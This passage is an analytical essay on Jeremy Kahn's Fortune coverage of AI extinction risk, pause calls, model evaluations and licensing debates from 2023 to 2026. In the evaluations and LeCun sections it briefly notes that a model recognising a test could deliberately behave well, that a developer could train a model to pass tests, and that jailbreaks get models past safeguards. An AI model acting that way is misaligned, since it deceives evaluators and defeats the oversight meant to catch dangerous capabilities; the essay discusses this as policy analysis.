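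Kahn's summary was too mild about training. He wrote that internal processes might be enough at that stage, provided that regulators and other labs were told the results. Shevlane and colleagues thought that a risky training run might one day need approval from an outside auditor or regulator. Kahn also did not mention their recommendation that a developer delay a run, or pause one already under way, if the results were sufficiently worrying. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, so employees of three leading labs had endorsed a conditional pause two months after the pause letter.

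Kahn did report that they wanted developers to consider training and testing risky models in isolation, and to be able to shut them down quickly. These precautions make sense only if a model can do harm before its release, a premise missing from his argument in March.

The tests have serious limits. A model that detects that it is being tested could deliberately behave well, as Kahn noted. Testers can also miss abilities: GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its answers. A developer could also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues considered evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

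### Cooperation between the labs

Toby Shevlane, the DeepMind researcher who led the work, told Kahn that any standard for deciding whether a system is safe to deploy would require tools for working out "What can it do? What can it not do?" He said outside testers would add accountability and check the model makers' claims.

Kahn found the paper "less interesting for these specifics" than as a sign that the labs were still talking to one another. OpenAI had largely attributed its secrecy about GPT-4 to competition, and Google had said it would be less open too. Kahn was unsure how long cooperation could last without a government-sponsored process. He thought it "probably a sensible measure" to protect companies from antitrust law when they discussed safety, as Google's Kent Walker had proposed that week.

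He had a point about the mood, but a paper by thirteen employees does not commit their three companies to anything. The paper's details also bear on his worry about competition. Shevlane and colleagues warned that sharing test results could reveal upcoming products to rivals and push them to rush their own. They suggested that labs report alignment problems promptly, with few details of how they had trained the model, and report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed some high threshold. The labs' ability to keep cooperating depends partly on rules like these.

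### The argument from a nonzero chance

Kahn himself argued that if the chance of extinction or another severe outcome was "nonzero", it was worth having "at least a few smart people" thinking about prevention.

This is an argument about expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Among about eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A small team that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 80 lives in expectation, enough to justify a few salaries. At the survey's median of 5%, the same proportional reduction would save four million. So the argument should persuade even people who think extinction very unlikely, as long as they believe the team could reduce the risk at all. Kahn did not defend that assumption, and someone who thinks it is too early to study the safety of machines that don't exist yet could reject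 it.

But the argument justifies very little beyond those few salaries. Almost any imaginable disaster has a nonzero chance of happening, so a nonzero chance doesn't show that AI deserves more attention than other dangers. Licensing, a pause, or making extinction a global priority would be much bigger commitments, and justifying them requires a rough estimate of the chance. The argument also doesn't address the AI ethics camp's main objection, which is to losing the attention of regulators and the public. People who think the chance is high will find Kahn's conclusion far too weak. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. If the risk is that high, paying a few smart people would be a wholly inadequate response.

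Kahn ended with a much bolder suggestion, writing that "the most sensible thing might be" for the companies to do as the protesters asked and stop work on more powerful systems until they understood how to control them. With no end date, that halt could last far longer than the six-month pause he had treated sympathetically in March. A nonzero chance cannot justify it, because everyone would go without the benefits of better models in the meantime. Kahn needed a substantial probability, which the survey provided, though not reliably. He also needed to answer Hinton's objection that others would carry on, but he did not. He settled for shared safety protocols as better than continuing to "race headlong" without them.

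### Fortune's coverage of the statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk on 30 May. Bove wrote Fortune's news report, and Meyer led his newsletter, Data Sheet, with the statement. Kahn wrote three paragraphs about it that day, among the news items in *This is why Nvidia deserves its $1 trillion valuation* (Kahn, 2023).

He named eight signatories: Hinton, Bengio, Altman, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the DeepMind cofounders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Meyer added Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and several people outside the industry, including the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years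 earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. Musk and Wozniak had not signed, and neither had anyone from Meta.

Kahn noted that many signatories had not signed the pause letter, and he found the statement "even vaguer" about policy. Meyer had already printed the part of Hendrycks's answer to Kahn about prompting more thought on policy. Kahn printed a longer version, in which Hendrycks also said the statement focused on "a shared understanding of the risks" among scientists, professors and technology leaders.

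Kahn replied that "there isn't actually a shared understanding of the risks", because many AI ethicists thought extinction extremely remote and a distraction from harms that were already happening. The wide spread of answers in the survey he had cited four days earlier supports him. Hendrycks's claim of a shared understanding is easier to defend if he meant only the people who had signed. Kahn overstated what they had signed. The statement has only "alongside", but he wrote that they wanted world leaders to take extinction from AI "as seriously as" nuclear war, and Bove similarly wrote "on par with".

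Meyer was much more hostile. He remained sceptical of the extinction risk and worried more that AI would fray society as social media had. He suspected that the lack of detail had attracted people like Altman, because the sentence played up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do. He feared that it would feed a moral panic and lead to bad policy. He also quoted a tweet by Emily Bender urging concern about the "real harms" that corporations and their people were doing, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

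Kahn referred readers to Meyer's article for more on the controversy but did not adopt these opinions. He had accused OpenAI of self-interest on licensing but made no such accusation about the extinction statement.

Kahn's 6 June newsletter in Fortune does not mention the statement. It mainly covers an OpenAI method for training models by rating each step of their reasoning, and Kahn mentions extinction only to explain why AI safety researchers care about alignment. The archive of Fortune's *Eye on AI* lists ten issues for May and June 2023, all under Kahn's byline, and no headline mentions the statement.

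## From June 2023 to 2026: the optimists' answer and the return of the pause question

On 14 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Kahn reported in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* that several optimists had spent the week countering an "increasingly vocal and influential A.I. doom narrative". He concentrated on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and on Yann LeCun of Meta.

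### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen had published a 7,000-word essay that divided people worried about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". He borrowed the terms from the economist Bruce Yandle, who used them to explain support for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, as Kahn summarised it, the Baptists are zealots who got their fear of extinction from cult-like movements such as effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The Bootleggers are businesspeople who exaggerate the danger to get rules that hold back their competitors.

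Kahn thought the essay worth reading and the analogy worth thinking about. But he accused Andreessen of attacking straw men and not engaging deeply with counterarguments, and found him "way too sanguine" about the harm existing AI systems could do to individuals and democracy.

The analogy helps explain who supports a rule, but not whether the rule is any good. Yandle's bootleggers made money from Sunday closing whether or not it helped drinkers. One person can also be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. When Dario Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Fortune (2026) called it as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, but did not accuse him of insincerity. Anthropic's work on catastrophic risk had also made its models more reliable, which business customers like.

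At least one of the supposed bootleggers has paid to oppose regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a political fund called Leading the Future set out in 2025 to discourage regulation, with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, the investor Ron Conway and the OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman. It would be odd for Brockman to support this fund if he wanted strict rules to keep competitors out.

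### LeCun on sandboxes, turbojets and language models

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and thought his friends were perhaps guilty of a failure of imagination. At a Meta press event in Paris, he called it "just preposterous" that people might accidentally build a superintelligence and lose control of it before they noticed. He said people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems that nobody had thoroughly tested in sealed-off computing environments.

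That argument holds only if the tests work and the sandbox contains the model. As Kahn had noted in May, a model that recognises a test may deliberately behave well. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was breached in the summer of 2026. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) grouped the breach with other "rogue AI" episodes. OpenAI responded by tightening security and pausing training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) noted in his newsletter of 18 August. The pause suggests that the company was worried about systems still under development as well as its released products. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape, but it makes "preposterous" too strong a word.

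LeCun also compared discussing AI safety in 2023 to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had invented yet. He said turbojets sound frightening in the abstract, but careful engineering and safety protocols made them one of the most reliable technologies.

This is a fair warning against writing detailed rules for an unknown machine, but it is much weaker as reassurance. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, whereas people who fear extinction are worried about an accident that would leave nobody to study it. Aviation is also heavily regulated, and within weeks Microsoft was citing it as a model for governing AI internationally.

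Finally, LeCun argued that people were extrapolating from the wrong kind of AI. Large language models are "auto-regressive", meaning they predict a word, add it to the text, and use the longer text to predict the next. LeCun considered these models brittle, prone to making things up and hard to steer, and he doubted that anyone could build guardrails that users couldn't easily get around. "They say it's not safe. They are right," he told reporters, but he added that this technology was not the future. He predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon language models for better algorithms.

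He already had a candidate in I-JEPA, a vision model Meta had just released. It learns by filling in large missing blocks of an image, predicting an abstract description of what belongs in each gap rather than every missing pixel. Kahn reported that it needed less computing power than many competing methods and beat many earlier ones on a wide range of vision tasks. LeCun called it the first step on his road to safe superhuman intelligence.

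Three and a half years later, his forecast has failed. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the tool for the hardest tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equaled it on one index and trailed it by three points on another. Both were developed directly from the language models LeCun expected to disappear, although developers now train them far more heavily on solving problems and connect them to tools. Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems.

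LeCun was right about the guardrails, however. In July 2026 Anthropic was still working with the American government on how to rate the danger of a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. This weakens his case more than a wrong forecast alone would, because he had conceded that language models were unsafe and argued that this wouldn't matter once they disappeared.

Kahn connected LeCun's views to the interests of his employer, Meta. LeCun accused the companies that favoured licensing of wanting to quash open-source competitors, and Kahn thought it "probably no coincidence" that Meta had firmly backed open-source AI. Two senators had just asked Meta whether it had been irresponsible to release its language model LLaMA. The company had meant to restrict LLaMA to selected researchers, but the whole model soon leaked online. Licensing would therefore have threatened Meta's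 strategy much as open-source models threatened OpenAI's, and Kahn was equally suspicious of both companies.

### The atom bomb, the airliner and the car

In *The atom bomb or the airliner?* (30 June 2023), Kahn argued that the fight over regulation would depend heavily on who found the best analogy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had tried out several on reporters during a visit to Europe, each implying a different way of governing AI.

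| Analogy | Who used it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Sam Altman and Gary Marcus | An international agency to police powerful systems, like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Airliner | Smith | Shared safety standards, like those of the International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Driving licence | Smith | A public authority that licenses everyone who qualifies |
| Engine and car | Smith | Separate requirements for foundation models and for the products built on them |

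Kahn was mainly interested in what these comparisons bring to mind. Nuclear power suggests mushroom clouds, while everyone wants planes to cross borders and stay in the air. He concluded that Microsoft wanted people to associate AI with familiar, mostly benign technologies.

The two international agencies also have different powers. The atomic agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The aviation organisation, which Kahn said had 192 member countries, agrees standards and leaves national regulators to certify the aircraft. Smith stressed that aviation authorities test aircraft during design and construction and monitor them afterwards, which is close to what Shevlane and colleagues had proposed for AI models in May. But a country that wanted to train a dangerous model in secret would have more to fear from inspectors than from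 a standards body.

Kahn asked Smith whether foundation models could comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, when their makers train them on too much internet text to guarantee that it contains no personal information. Smith replied that a safe car needs a safe engine and much else, and that many of the privacy problems probably involved the car as much as the engine. Kahn suspected that this answer would confuse readers. The problem he had raised was about training data, so it belongs to the engine, and a well-designed product cannot fully solve it.

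Kahn also noticed an awkward implication of the airliner comparison. Only a handful of companies compete effectively in selling commercial airliners, at least in part because the safety standards are so hard to meet. The cost of developing an aircraft must explain much of that as well, and the largest AI models are also expensive to develop. Strict standards might therefore have little effect on the number of companies at the frontier but a large effect on the smaller developers behind them.

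### Regulatory capture

The charge of regulatory capture rests mainly on the concern about smaller developers. A company can capture regulation just by persuading the government to require something that the company can do easily and its competitors can't, without bribing anyone or breaking a rule.

Microsoft's plan had such a requirement. Kahn (2023) reported on 25 May, in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*, that the company wanted a new American agency to license highly capable foundation models and the data centres that train and run them. Developers would also have to "know" their cloud, their customers and their content, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Microsoft could do this because its customers use its models through a service it controls. The developer of an open-source model cannot, because anyone can download the model and use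 it for almost anything. Licensing data centres also had a weakness, because a start-up called Together had proposed training large models on spare computing capacity, including people's laptops.

When Kahn put the charge to him, Smith compared an AI licence to a driving licence. Governments require one for public safety, and millions of people still take lessons and pass the test. He added that governments, not companies, write the rules, and he hoped they would find a way to achieve more than one goal at once.

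Neither reply is convincing. A learner can pass a driving test by becoming a better driver, but even skilled open-source developers cannot identify everyone who has downloaded their work. A closer comparison would be a rule that made carmakers vouch for every later owner. Pointing out that governments write the rules does not answer the charge of capture, which is about who influences governments. Google provided better evidence for the defence that week, when it asked existing regulators to extend their rules to AI but did not call for a new agency. This suggests that the large companies did not share a single plan.

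The comparison with driving returned in August 2026, when David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn answered in his headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

By then the United States had something like licensing, but it had not worked as the theory of capture predicts, because the immediate loser was a leading laboratory. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to disable both for all users until the government relented about two weeks later. Kahn (2026) concluded in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the country ran "essentially a licensing regime" while officially denying it, with opaque rules that officials seemed to make up as they went along. More American businesses began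 to talk about open-source models, and Kahn pointed out that the most capable of those were Chinese.

Altman and Smith had asked for a different kind of licensing, with published requirements that a company could prepare to meet. A system closer to theirs may be coming. Kahn cited a Financial Times report that officials were working with leading labs on "voluntary standards" for cybersecurity, and a lab that met them could reasonably expect to release its model. Labs that help write such standards can make them easy to meet. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

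Kahn has kept asking how safety rules would affect open-source developers. In October 2026 he examined strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if the company was not careless. The idea was gaining support, but Kahn (2026) warned in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might not work and could curtail open-source development.

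### Extinction in *Mastering AI*

In *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, his summary of *Mastering AI*, Kahn (2024) called the chance that a superintelligent system would threaten humanity's existence "remote" but "not completely nonexistent". He thought it wise to devote some effort to removing that risk, as long as this did not "distract or crowd out" work on more immediate problems.

This is still the nonzero-chance argument he made in May 2023, but he now ranked the dangers. He gave most of his attention to risks he said were already present, including fraud, lower wages, concentrated corporate power, tension between the United States and China, and the loss of people's writing and critical thinking skills. The condition about crowding out also answers the AI ethics camp's main objection, which he had reported in 2023 but not addressed.

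His remedies followed the same order. His main priority was to keep human judgement and empathy central in fields such as policing, war, lending and welfare. He also proposed testing how well people perform with AI, and a targeted robot tax to discourage companies from replacing workers with it. None of these would stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model. In May 2023 he had suggested that stopping might be "the most sensible thing", so the summary shifts clearly back towards present harms.

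### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Beatrice Nolan, not Kahn, covered it for Fortune. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) described signatories ranging from scientists and celebrities to faith leaders. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 names, including five Nobel laureates.

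This time the institute set conditions for ending the halt, which the pause letter had not done. The prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute also dropped the letter's fixed period and its comparison with GPT-4. That makes the prohibition harder to apply, because a company can say that its next model will fall short of superintelligence, and nobody can be sure until the company has trained it.

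Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that "doomers" had lost their influence with American policymakers. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the pause letter.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

The next appeal came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within two weeks it had 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026). Semafor reported that Amodei signed.

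The employees wanted the "option to buy time" or, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, tools to slow development if it ever became necessary. The Deseret News article overstates the request by describing it as a call to slow down until people can control the models. The employees asked the government because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained, no single lab could risk slowing down alone. The Future of Life Institute had said much the same about the labs in 2023.

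In his newsletter of 15 September, Kahn wrote that existential risk had worried some people in AI for decades but had never taken hold with the public as climate change or nuclear war had. Now warnings from current and former AI company employees had dominated the news for a week. The best known came from Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahn drew on an article by his colleague Nick Lichtenberg to explain why Coxon had got through to the public when more famous people had not. Readers had seen coverage of the Hugging Face breach and had used AI agents themselves, so losing control of AI no longer sounded so strange. Anthropic's upcoming IPO probably helped too.

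The companies' leaders responded within days. Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that OpenAI favoured a coordinated slowdown with its rivals, and hinted that talks had begun. Amodei called for the frontier labs in democratic countries to slow down or pause together, and promised that independent evaluators would work permanently at Anthropic's offices. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace by the evening of 12 September.

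Amodei thought some of this coordination would need an exemption from antitrust law. In May 2023, Kahn had supported a similar protection for safety discussions. Exempting an agreement to delay products would go much further than exempting safety discussions, though, because the delay would directly harm customers.

After years in which regulation had mostly stalled, Kahn wrote, the air was "electric with possibility". In his November feature on the "singularity", the supposed point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up, he described an "unnerving sense of vertigo" and a feeling that the technology was moving too fast to control or understand. This sounds more worried than his 2024 summary, but he had used "vertigo" there too, about ChatGPT's debut. He was describing a mood, not revising his estimate that the chance of extinction is remote. His sense of what governments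 might do, however, had clearly changed.

### "At least not yet"

In March 2023 Kahn wrote that a six-month pause would almost certainly need governments to act together, and that they were unlikely to do so, "at least not yet". Joint action stayed unlikely for more than three years. Even in May 2026, American policy could change direction within days. On 19 May Fortune ran a newsletter headlined "Washington suddenly warms to regulating AI". Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that, in the same week, tech billionaires persuaded President Trump to back off an executive order on AI.

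In the autumn the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Republican chairman of the House energy and commerce committee, Brett Guthrie, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). At its first meeting the force commissioned a report on AI risk and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. In November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The same month Representative Lori Trahan added a new category of catastrophic risk to her FRONTIER Act, for AI systems that build better AI systems. Most of these measures were proposals or inquiries, and none was a pause agreed by several governments.

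In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked legislators for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause.

His wait is shorter than the pause letter's six months, but it would recur. If a company made one such leap a year, it would spend between a sixth and a quarter of its time waiting, though researchers could presumably keep working with older models. The power to block training is the more radical proposal, because it would let a government stop a dangerous model before anyone had built it. The product-release rules that suited Kahn's argument in March 2023 could not do that.

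Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". As with Smith's licences, that accusation should be judged by whether smaller developers could meet the requirements. A 60-day wait places no burden on a company nowhere near the frontier, but mandatory assessments and resident evaluators could be a heavy burden for a small lab approaching it. The effect on smaller developers would depend largely on the threshold, as it did with the licences Altman asked for in 2023.

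By late 2026 the heads of companies that had mostly ignored the pause letter were asking to be slowed down. Trump resisted the September calls and lashed out at Anthropic. The main obstacle, which Kahn had identified at the start, was that governments had still not agreed to act together.
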